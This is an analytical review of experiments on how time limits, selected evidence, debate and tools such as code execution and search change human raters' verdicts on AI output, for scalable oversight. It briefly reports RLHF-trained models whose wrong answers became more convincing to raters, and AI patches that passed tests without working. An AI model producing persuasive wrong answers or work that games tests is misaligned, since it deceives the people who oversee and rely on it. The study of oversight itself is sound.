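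|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (from QuALITY) |

The 89% figure doesn't support the conclusion that debate is almost as good for people as reading the story. Khan and colleagues never gave their human judges the text. They took the figure from the untimed readers of QuALITY's hard questions. Those readers chose among four answers, and their questions included some that careful people disagreed about. Khan and colleagues used two answers and kept only questions that every untimed reader had got right, so they treat 89% as a minimum for what people with the text could achieve. Michael and colleagues had the same problem and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from their debaters' ratings of the gold labels.

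The figures for GPT-4-Turbo are a better guide to the value of source access, because Khan and colleagues measured them all themselves and no time limit was involved. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between knowing only the question and having the full story. The remaining 17 points are the accuracy the judge lost by seeing only what two debaters chose to quote and argue.

People were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or asked the debaters questions between rounds. AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and weaker ones became much less accurate as debates went on. These results give some reason to doubt the advice to make judges wait for another round, although a human judge who has seen only opening statements may still need one.

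Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate when they selected debaters' arguments more strongly for persuasiveness, but less accurate when they did the same with consultants. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, where a person sees one answer and nobody argues against it. Wen and colleagues found the same danger in models they trained with RLHF, whose wrong answers became more convincing after the training.

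Debate is less useful when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate, consultancy and direct answering across many kinds of task, with AI models as judges. On tasks with no information gap, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and it sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. This suggests that much of debate's benefit on the QuALITY stories comes from the quotations, which let the judge see parts of a text it otherwise couldn't read.

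### Judges who already have an opinion

People who rate answers about medicine or law usually start with some beliefs, unlike judges asked about the plot of a science-fiction story they have never seen. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such beliefs when they are wrong. Participants chose between two statements about science or technology, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely gave up on researching them. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn, and chose again. Participants had no source text and were told not to look anything up.

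Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant improvement. The final score is less impressive, since 92 random guesses would include 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. Because the judges started below 50%, even random changes of mind would have tended to raise their score.

But people who started with the wrong answer were more likely to switch. Of those 54 people, 19 (35%) changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) changed to the wrong one. In consultancy, the 80 participants switched at similar rates whether they started wrong (16 of 39) or right (18 of 41). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, the largest increase in any of the single-judge conditions. A rater's confidence after hearing from one side is therefore a poor sign that the verdict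 is right.

Additional time for discussion made little difference. In another condition, people who had read a debate discussed it with one to three others for 3 to 10 minutes. Of 127 people, 80 had the right answer before the discussion and 79 had it afterwards. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judgments without discussion. They grouped judges in threes after the fact and weighted each vote by confidence, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. AI judges, many of which started with much higher accuracy than people, gained less consistently from debate. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

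None of these judges could check the claims for themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people the time and sources to do so. Each of the 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated which of two answers was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and estimated once more. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

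GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. After 20 minutes of research per question, participants scored 74% without the list and 73% with it. Ten others who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main groups, and another two scored lower than almost all of them.

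Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many small claims, most of them true, and a person who verifies several of them may come to trust the conclusion too.

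That explanation is plausible, but the rise in confidence doesn't prove it. People searching the web may be misled by the same questions as GPT-4, because both depend on similar sources. Researchers could test this by comparing people who had and hadn't seen the wrong answer, using only questions that mislead GPT-4. If confidence in that answer rose equally in both groups, the sources would be the cause.

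An earlier study in the same paper suggests one way to reduce the problem. In it, 192 people questioned a chatbot for about seven minutes per question, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but it was associated with better accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong. That improvement comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

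This matters for long reviews of AI output because reviewers normally read the output before they check it, and an hour of checking may make them more confident in a mistake. When a question has a definite answer, it is safer for reviewers to work out their own answer, as QuALITY's untimed readers did, before they see the model's.

### Telling time, evidence and selection apart

The effect of better selected evidence is the easiest to identify in these experiments, because the 90-second experiment changed only the snippets and kept the story, questions and time limit the same. Debate and consultancy also differ in who selects the evidence, but they differ in other ways too, such as the number of speakers and the length of the exchange.

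There is much less evidence on the effect of extra seconds. The pilots tested only time limits too short for anyone to read more than a small part of the story, and the five-minute experiment used different judges. Neither shows what an hour with the text would have added.

Only AI judges, not human ones, faced the same kind of question both with the full story and with a debate about it. Testing this comparison in humans would take four groups drawn from the same pool of people and answering the same questions. Two groups would get the full story, one for three minutes and one for an hour. The other two would get only quotations chosen by opposing sides, with the same two time limits. If judges with only quotations did nearly as well as those who had the story for an hour, companies could replace much of their long review with a few well-chosen passages. If they did well on questions about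 plot details but badly on questions about motives and themes, raters would still need the whole text for the second kind.

Until someone runs that experiment, the easiest way to help hurried raters is probably to show them verified passages chosen by people or models with opposing aims. In the 90-second experiment, such passages made judges faster and more accurate.

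## How much does extra time alone change a verdict?

The time limits in the reading and debate experiments restricted both how much of a story people could read and how long they could think. A cleaner method is to ask someone for a verdict, give them more time with the same material, and ask again.

### Counting changes in both directions

The verdict change rate is the share of items on which the second verdict differs from the first. If $w$ is the share of verdicts that go from wrong to right, and $h$ the share that go from right to wrong, then for a yes-or-no question

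$$\text{change rate} = w + h, \qquad \text{net gain} = w - h$$

The net gain also equals the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. When a question has more than two possible answers, people can switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the change rate without affecting the net gain.

Here are two invented groups of raters, who each judge 100 items quickly and then again at leisure.

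| First verdict → second verdict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 69 | 55 |
| Wrong → right | 7 | 21 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong → wrong | 23 | 9 |
| Verdict change rate | 8% | 36% |
| Net gain | +6 points | +6 points |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76% in both groups. In group A, nearly every change corrects a mistake. In group B, 15 of the 36 changes replace a right verdict with a wrong one, so treating every change as proof of an error in the quick rating would be wrong about two times in five. Many of group B's changes look like guesses, and pooling several people's verdicts might help this group more than extra time would.

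An experiment that gives different people different time limits measures only the net gain from extra time. To measure how often extra time changes a verdict, researchers have to ask the same person twice. But people who have just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent or to get to the next question.

### Time given and time taken

Comparing slow verdicts with fast ones can hide the benefit of extra time if raters, rather than the researcher, decide how long to spend, because people spend longer on items they find difficult. Suppose a rater spends 10 seconds on each of 80 easy items and gets 95% right, then spends a minute on each of 20 hard items and gets 60% right. The slow answers are 35 points less accurate than the fast ones. But if the rater would have got only half of the hard items right after 10 seconds, the extra 50 seconds raised accuracy on them by 10 points. In *Time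 to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error*, Smucker and Jethani (2012), who were doing research on search engines, treated the time a person spends on a judgment as a possible sign of a mistake.

Assigning the time at random removes this problem, but most experiments assign only a maximum. People can still finish early, as most of the 90-second debate judges did.

### Up to eight minutes on a political claim

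The dataset that Evans and colleagues built to study slow judgment follows the ask-again design closely. People estimated the probability that a statement was true, and could revise the estimate twice as they got more time. Some statements were about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. For these, people had 15 seconds, then 60 more, then 180 more, and were not allowed to look anything up. Other statements were claims by American politicians and journalists, which professional fact-checkers had already judged. For these, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could use a search engine.

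In the estimation task, 619 people made 18,577 judgments, and in the political task, 594 people made 7,974. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. A pilot with paid crowd workers had gone badly because the researchers couldn't find a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to every question and looking up the quantities.

First answers were often close to 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other as they went on. Those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answers. Slow answers were more accurate on average than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

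After up to eight minutes with a search engine, the volunteers in Evans and colleagues' study scored only slightly better than someone who always answered 50%. The study scored answers by squared error, so lower is better. Giving 80% to a true statement scores $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$, giving 80% to a false one scores 0.64, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The paper plots people's errors but gives no average for these slow answers. We can get the average from a test in which algorithms predicted people's slow answers. One simple model, "Clairvoyant", always predicted the true answer with full confidence, so its error equals the people's own error, which was 0.216 for quantities and 0.242 for political claims.

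They weren't simply guessing, though. Let $p$ be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer. Another model in the same test always predicted 50%, and its error on the political claims, 0.137, is the average of $(p - \tfrac12)^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\overline{(1-p)^2} = \tfrac14 - \overline{(p - \tfrac12)} + \overline{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

where a bar means an average. Putting in 0.242 and 0.137 gives an average $p$ of about 64.5%. For quantities the same sum gives 67%. So people leaned the right way, but too many of them were very sure of something false. If their answers had been as reliable as they were confident, the error on political claims would have been about 0.11. Mistakes in the fact-checkers' labels may account for part of the difference, but probably not for most of it.

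Extra time made the volunteers more confident, and much of that confidence was misplaced. Recchia and colleagues saw something similar when people spent 20 minutes researching an answer from GPT-4. Both results are relevant to how much a company should expect from a few more minutes of review.

Evans and colleagues blamed the small difference between fast and slow answers in their dataset on the tasks, which needed too little thought and research. They argued that a better task would be one where each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly, because people are reluctant to continue when more work is unlikely to help. The volunteers could also stop early, so some of the "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less.

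The other faults made slow answers hard to predict. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of them were equally skilled. Many questions were so easy that people gave 95% or more, or so hard that they stayed near 50%, and the researchers could learn little about individual people from either kind of answer. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn which wordings signal a hard question. The researchers began a third task, in which scientists judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

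The fast answers were still informative. The best algorithm for the estimation task predicted people's slow answers with an error of 0.098 when it could learn from all the other slow answers. When the researchers hid the slow answers for 97% of the question-and-person pairs used for learning, the error rose only to 0.114, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%. This is partly due to the fault already mentioned, since a slow answer that hardly differs from the fast one is easy to predict.

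Evans and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed, but anyone could calculate this from the individual answers, which Ought has put online. It would be useful to know how often people crossed 50%, and in which direction.

Even the slow answers in this dataset fell within the usual limit of about ten minutes for a quick rating. The experiment compares very hasty verdicts with moderately hasty ones, and does not test how an afternoon of research would have affected them.

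### First answers that feel right

Psychologists who study reasoning have long used a similar design, called the two-response method. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. Bago and De Neys (2017) used it with two kinds of problem. One describes, for example, a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and asks whether a member described as strong is more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but engineers far outnumber boxers in the group. The other asks whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises, when it may be believable but invalid, or valid but hard to believe.

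The researchers wanted first answers that involved as little thought as possible, so they ran four versions with 419 people in total. In the simplest version, they only told people to answer quickly. Another had a deadline of three seconds, about the time a separate group had needed just to read the final screen and click. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of dots while they gave their first answer, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. Results were similar in all four.

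The table gives averages for the problems on which intuition and logic point to different answers.

| First answer → final answer | Group sizes | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong → right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right → wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong → wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Verdict change rate | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Net gain | +6.9 points | +2.4 points |

With unlimited time, people corrected only 15% of their wrong first answers on the problems about groups and 11% on the logic problems. Most of their correct final answers had been correct from the start. Even with the extra time, they were right less than half the time on questions with two options. On problems where intuition and logic agree, they also changed few answers, and the net gain was under three points.

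Some caution is warranted because participants earned 30 to 50 cents for a session that the researchers expected to last about 20 minutes, which gave them little reason to keep thinking about an answer that already seemed fine. In the version with both the dots and the deadline, they also had to remember the pattern while giving their second answer, so that answer was not completely free of constraints. But the volunteers in Evans's experiment, who cared about accuracy and had nothing to memorise, also tended to keep their confident first answers.

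According to the psychologist Valerie Thompson, who helped to develop the two-response method, an intuitive answer comes with a "Feeling of Rightness" that governs whether people stop thinking or reconsider (*INSTINCT VS REASON*, the abstract of a conference talk). In experiments with two kinds of reasoning problem, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found that answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel more right (*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*).

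If that carries over to AI output, a longer time limit would help least with the most dangerous errors, which are wrong answers that read fluently. Raters would use the extra time when a clumsy answer made them hesitate, but they would approve a fluent one in twenty seconds even with ten minutes allowed. This is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was rating AI output, but it fits the rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF had made a model's wrong answers more coherent.

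### A time limit that improved verdicts

Raters sometimes do better with less time. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They compared the workers' judgments with those of expert assessors, which are usually the reference standard for evaluating search engines. Workers with a time limit agreed with the experts more than workers without one, and limits of 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results.

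More time can't make a document harder to judge, but Maddalena suggests in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, that a generous allowance may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. A deadline could therefore help by keeping the same person's attention on the page or by changing who takes the job. A company that recruits and trains its own raters would benefit from a limit only if distraction is the problem.

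The task also suits a quick look, because thirty seconds is usually enough to see what a document is about and the workers were not checking whether it was true. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, as Maddalena acknowledges, so agreement with experts is a weaker test of accuracy than agreement with a known fact. A time limit could even raise agreement by making the workers rely on the same obvious cues as the experts.

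Like the debate judges who stopped too early, crowd workers without a time limit aren't necessarily careful. They may be paid per item and have several other tasks open.

### Small tumours on 129 slides

Time seems to have made a much bigger difference to pathologists in CAMELYON16, a research competition that ran from November 2015 to November 2016. Its organisers wanted to compare software with humans at detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The test used 129 slides of lymph-node tissue from patients at two Dutch hospitals, and 49 of the slides contained cancer.

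Eleven pathologists examined the slides under a microscope and rated each on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". The organisers set a two-hour limit for all the slides, based on a trial with four other pathologists, but did not penalise anyone who went over it. The eleven took between 72 and 180 minutes, with a median of 120, or 56 seconds per slide. Another pathologist worked without a time limit, marked every cluster of cancer cells on a computer screen, and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

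The reference standard was better than a second opinion because it added a chemical test to the longer review. Two students outlined the tumours, and one of two expert pathologists checked each slide in detail. For every difficult slide, and every slide that looked clean under the ordinary dye, they also used a stain that picks out tumour cells the eye misses on an ordinary slide.

The main score was the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one slide with cancer and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives the cancerous slide the more suspicious rating, with a tie counting as half:

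$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{cancer}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{cancer}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect evaluator scores 1.

| | Eleven pathologists, about 1 minute per slide (average) | One pathologist, about 14 minutes per slide |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.810 | 0.966 |
| Cancerous slides detected | 62.8% | 93.8% |
| Clean slides judged clean | 98.5% | 98.7% |

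The hurried pathologists missed 37% of the cancerous slides, about 18 of the 49, while the unhurried one missed 3. Both almost never raised a false alarm. The hurried pathologists' overall accuracy was about 85% despite the missed cancers.

The hurried pathologists missed small tumours far more often than large ones. They detected the cancer 92.9% of the time when a slide contained a cluster at least 2 mm across, but only 38.3% of the time when the largest cluster was between 0.2 and 2 mm. Even the best of them missed 37% of the slides with these smaller clusters. They clearly knew what cancer looks like, so the most likely reason is that in under a minute they never looked closely at the right spot.

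The hurried pathologists also seem to have been unaware that they had missed anything. If an evaluator gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the two percentages in the lower rows of the table. For these pathologists that average is 0.807, almost the same as the 0.810 they scored with their five-step ratings. The finer steps therefore added hardly any information, and a slide with an overlooked tumour got much the same rating as a clean one. In Evans's experiment, people who were unsure answered near 50%, so those items could be sent to a longer review. A similar rule would have failed to flag most of the missed cancers on these slides.

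The main weakness of the comparison is that only one pathologist did the long review, so the gap may not be due to time alone. The 95% confidence interval around the unhurried pathologist's AUC, 0.927 to 0.998, allows for a different draw of slides but doesn't cover how another pathologist would have done with 30 hours. The other eleven pathologists' AUCs ranged from 0.738 to 0.884. If time made no difference and all twelve came from the same pool, the unhurried one would still have had a one-in-twelve chance of scoring highest. The lead over the second-best score makes luck less likely, but this pathologist had more than ten years of diagnostic experience, and the organisers may well have picked someone unusually good.

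The unhurried pathologist also worked on digital images at high magnification and had to mark every tumour, which requires a complete search, while the others used glass slides and gave one rating per slide. Dutch laboratories must run the special stain on any slide that looks clean, so pathologists there may be used to relying on this second check. The test contained more small tumours than a hospital would normally see, which raises the average miss rate above that of routine work.

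Even so, only a very large difference in skill could account for 15 extra missed slides, and the misses are concentrated where too little searching time would produce them. Time probably accounts for most of the gap, though a proper test would give several pathologists the 30 hours.

Even after thirty hours, the unhurried pathologist missed 27.6% of the individual tumour clusters. Most slides with a missed cluster must have had another that they found, since the pathologist judged only three cancerous slides clean.

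### Longer reviews of advertisements

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-made advertisements, suggests the opposite. It describes how reviewers at an advertising company check 15-second videos that AI models generate from a shop's product pages. The models often get product details wrong, for example by adding a pocket to trousers or misplacing a suitcase wheel. A reviewer watches the video, compares it with the catalogue photos, and marks each scene that shows the product incorrectly.

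In the normal process, AI checkers list possible faults first, and reviewers accept or reject each one and add their own. The researchers later had two people review 60 of the advertisements with these lists hidden. On average, these two marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes, whereas a majority of the reviewers who saw the lists had marked it as wrong in 58%. The median review took 2.9 minutes without the lists and 4.1 minutes with them.

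The shorter time apparently does not explain the difference. Among the reviews without lists, the researchers picked out those that had lasted at least 4.1 minutes. These reviewers marked 35% of scenes, while the majority with lists marked 65% on the same advertisements. Both figures are higher than for the full set of 60, probably because reviewers chose to spend longer on advertisements with more wrong in them. Comparing results on the same advertisements at least partly allows for this, and a large gap remains.

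One of the two reviewers had reviewed the same advertisements with the lists two weeks earlier. This person marked 57% of scenes with the lists and 19% without them, even though any memory of the faults should have helped the second time. Without the lists, the reviewer's median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 advertisements to 1.5 for the last 20, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. With the lists, the shares for the same two groups had been 61% and 59%. This is only one person, but tiredness or boredom is an obvious risk in any long review, and unlimited time does not prevent it.

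Some of the extra marks from reviewers with lists may not be real faults that the others missed. Nobody labelled these scenes independently, and some reviewers may have accepted false suggestions because they came from the software. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how many of the extra marks are right.

Another set of 120 scenes, which people labelled without seeing the product checker's output, allows a rough estimate of how many scenes in the main round were faulty. The checker's results on that set imply that it flagged about 26 of the 29 faulty scenes and about 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the main round, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same in both sets, about 65% of the main-round scenes were faulty, which is close to the 60% that the majority marked. The rates may well differ, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that many of the extra marks were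 correct and that the longer unaided reviews missed a lot.

### Where extra time pays

A pathologist gained a great deal from 13 more minutes per slide, and an advertising reviewer apparently gained little from an extra minute or two on a 15-second video. One way to make sense of this is to split the chance of finding a flaw into two parts:

$$P(\text{found by time } t) = c(t) \times d$$

Here $c(t)$ is the share of the material that a reviewer has examined closely after time $t$, and $d$ is the chance of recognising the flaw when looking straight at it. Extra time mainly raises $c(t)$, so it helps most when the reviewer has examined little of the material so far and would recognise the flaw on seeing it.

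Small tumours fit this description, as do a single wrong date in a long report and one false sentence in the summary of a novel. Large tumours don't, because a pathologist can see them almost at once, and the one-minute reviews caught nearly all of them. Evans and colleagues recommended that future experiments use tasks like the first three, where each additional bit of work improves the answer a little.

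With the advertisements, $c(t)$ is high from early on, since anyone can watch a 15-second video several times in three minutes. But an extra pocket looks normal unless the reviewer thinks to compare the pockets with the photo. A pointer to the pocket solves this at once. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw with the lists, 26 of the 29 product faults that the checker had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer each, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged faults. The verified passages in the debate experiments may have helped judges similarly, by showing them where to look.

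The reasoning problems are a clearer case. People have read the whole problem within three seconds and have nothing left to search, so someone who doesn't think of using the group sizes may still not have thought of it after an hour. People also nearly finish judging whether a document is on topic after a first look, but $d$ is high for that task, so their quick verdicts are already good.

This split is a simplification, because thinking can also raise $d$. Some people corrected their first answers, and someone checking a calculation may understand it better the third time through. No experiment has varied both the length of the material and the difficulty of recognising the flaw with the same reviewers. CAMELYON16 comes closest, since the same eleven people looked for large and small tumours in the same session.

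A company could run its own test cheaply by giving raters outputs with known flaws, randomly assigning them three or thirty minutes per output, and requiring them to spend most of that time on it. It would then sort the results by how hidden each flaw was. If the thirty-minute group finds more of the flaws buried deep in long outputs but no more of those in short ones, longer limits are worth paying for on the long outputs, while the money for short ones would be better spent on pointers, training or tools.

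## What changes when the reviewer can run code, search or check sources?

Some flaws in AI output don't show on the page, so a rater can miss them however long they read. The code for a website may look tidy even though its buttons do nothing, and an invented court case has the same format as a real one. To find such flaws, a rater needs to run the program, search the web, or open the file that the answer describes. Few researchers have randomly assigned these tools to raters. Most ask a better-equipped reviewer to judge outputs that someone else has already rated, and the second reviewer usually brings more skill and care as well as better tools.

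### Running the program before voting

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models for a program and try both results before voting. If someone asks for a photo gallery, both models may write plausible code, and the visitor has to run it to see that only one gallery works properly. Visitors can click and type in the programs and edit their code. The site shows both programs at the same time so that nobody favours the faster model. Visitors then vote for one program, a tie, or "both bad".

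The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run in the visitor's session. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. These times leave out any reading of the code, but the votes were mostly quick ratings by people who could run the code.

Two programmers with more than five years of experience then judged 470 of the comparisons again, without seeing the original votes. They had to run every program and use it carefully, and had up to ten minutes per comparison. One disagreed with the original vote in 19.6% of cases and the other in 14.0%. The two experts disagreed with each other in 16.8% of cases, which is the average of those two rates. By this measure, ordinary voters agreed with the experts as often, on average, as the experts agreed with each other.

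The same figures limit how often both experts can have overruled a voter. The percentages correspond to 378 and 404 agreements between voter and expert, and 391 between the experts. When all three people agree on a comparison, it contributes three of these agreements. Otherwise it contributes at most one. If $n$ is the number of comparisons on which all three agreed, then

$$378 + 404 + 391 \le 3n + (470 - n)$$

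so $n$ is at least 352. The experts agreed with each other 391 times, which leaves at most 39 cases, or 8%, where both of them chose the same verdict and the voter chose another. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the way people used the programs. Two programs may both work but respond differently to a bad input, and people who try different things will prefer different programs.

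We can't tell from this how much execution access helped, because the voters had it too. Zhuo and colleagues had no group of people who voted from the code alone, and made that comparison only with AI judges. Fifteen models predicted the human votes, first from the code alone and then with error logs and screenshots added. Thirteen of them improved, and the median change across all fifteen was a gain of 5.3 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two, both InternVL3 models, got much worse, and one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

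Among the thirteen that improved, the average gain was 14 points for diagrams, 7 for problem solving, 5 for games and 3 for web design. (The paper's text puts problem solving among the smaller gains, but its results table does not support this.) The large gain for diagrams makes sense, since it is hard to picture a diagram from its code. But "accuracy" here means agreement with voters who had seen the programs run. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the same attractive colours as the voters, which would not make a judge better at finding bugs.

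Being able to run code also helps only if the rater tries the right inputs, and the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often didn't.

### Patches that pass the tests

Automated tests remove that dependence on the rater's choice of inputs. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its patch (the code change it proposes). The tests come from the people who originally fixed the problem. Because the tests return the same result every time, they are a convenient reference standard.

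METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared such tests with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 problems from two large software projects and passed all the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects.

That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because only 4 of the 15 reviewed patches had passed the tests. If half of all test-passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain no good ones about 6% of the time. The specific faults in those four are more informative. One had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make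 each one ready to merge.

The follow-up, METR (2026), was larger and used better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which patches came from AI.

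The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection did not prove that a patch was bad. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

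Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one, which may not be true. METR notes that reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, since the projects had already merged them. If that made the reviewers more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The AI models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise a patch after comments.

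Whether a rejection means the tests were wrong depends on the maintainer's reason. Maintainers gave three main ones: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. In the first two cases, code that didn't work had passed the tests. In the third, the code may have done everything the tests required but been too long or too different from the rest of the project. A company could ignore some of those complaints if it only wanted working code, but not if it had to maintain the code for years.

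The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that reviewers normally have, because METR had placed the patches in old versions of the projects where those checks no longer worked. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to review the patches without running any. Their advantage over the tests was their knowledge of the project. METR also had them record how long each review took, but its write-up doesn't report the times, so the study can't show whether slower reviews found more faults.

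Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests can fail a different but valid solution. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests, so this rate is probably lower than it would be for tests taken straight from a project.

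### Checking votes and facts with a search engine

BigCodeArena extends an older website, Chatbot Arena, where visitors put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They learn the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. They don't have to check any facts before they vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had Berkeley graduate students check a sample of these votes without knowing which model had written which answer. The students were told to verify the answers carefully with a search engine or other sources, and took 3 to 5 minutes per comparison on average. That is still within the range of a quick rating, so the recheck mainly tests the effect of searching, along with the students' skill and care. The table gives the verdict change rates for this recheck and for BigCodeArena.

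| Who disagreed | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | Programs in BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and first expert | 27.2% | 26.2% | 19.6% |
| Voter and second expert | 22.2% | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| The two experts | 10.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |

In the first column, voters and experts disagreed more than twice as often as the two experts disagreed with each other. In the second, the two rates were almost the same on average, and one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. A single error rate for crowd votes would not show this difference between the columns. Llama-2-13B was the weaker opponent, so its answers may have contained more errors that a search could expose.

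Chiang and colleagues attribute the extra disagreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts did favour the stronger model more, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 89.4% and 86.9% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the voters. But careless clicking would have a similar effect. If GPT-4-Turbo deserved to win 88% of the time and 9% of voters pressed the wrong button at random, it would win about 81% of the votes. Separating the two explanations would require sorting the changed verdicts by whether the losing answer contained a false statement.

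These are also old votes on old models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen since then, so a recheck today might give different rates even if voters were just as careful.

Single claims can be judged more clearly than whole conversations. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tested SAFE, a system that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one through Google Search. SAFE disagreed with crowd workers' labels from an earlier study on 28% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers checked 100 of these disagreements with full internet access, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the crowd worker in 19.

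If those 100 cases are typical, the crowd workers were wrong and SAFE was right on about 21% of all the claims ($0.28 \times 0.76$). The crowd's true error rate could be higher, because nobody rechecked the claims on which the crowd and SAFE agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of those. But the crowd workers had checked claims against Wikipedia, while the researchers could use any source. Part of the 21% therefore reflects the workers' narrower access to sources, and they may have read Wikipedia correctly in those cases.

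The wording of an answer affects which errors people look for. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. They compared these marks with their own careful checks and found that workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. A search engine would therefore help less if raters used it only when an answer sounded doubtful. Requiring raters to look up certain claims, whatever the tone, would avoid this problem, though some searches would be wasted.

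### Half an hour on the web without the expertise

Even a long search may not be enough in a specialist subject. In *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had experts write difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field got 65% of them right. Skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, got 34%.

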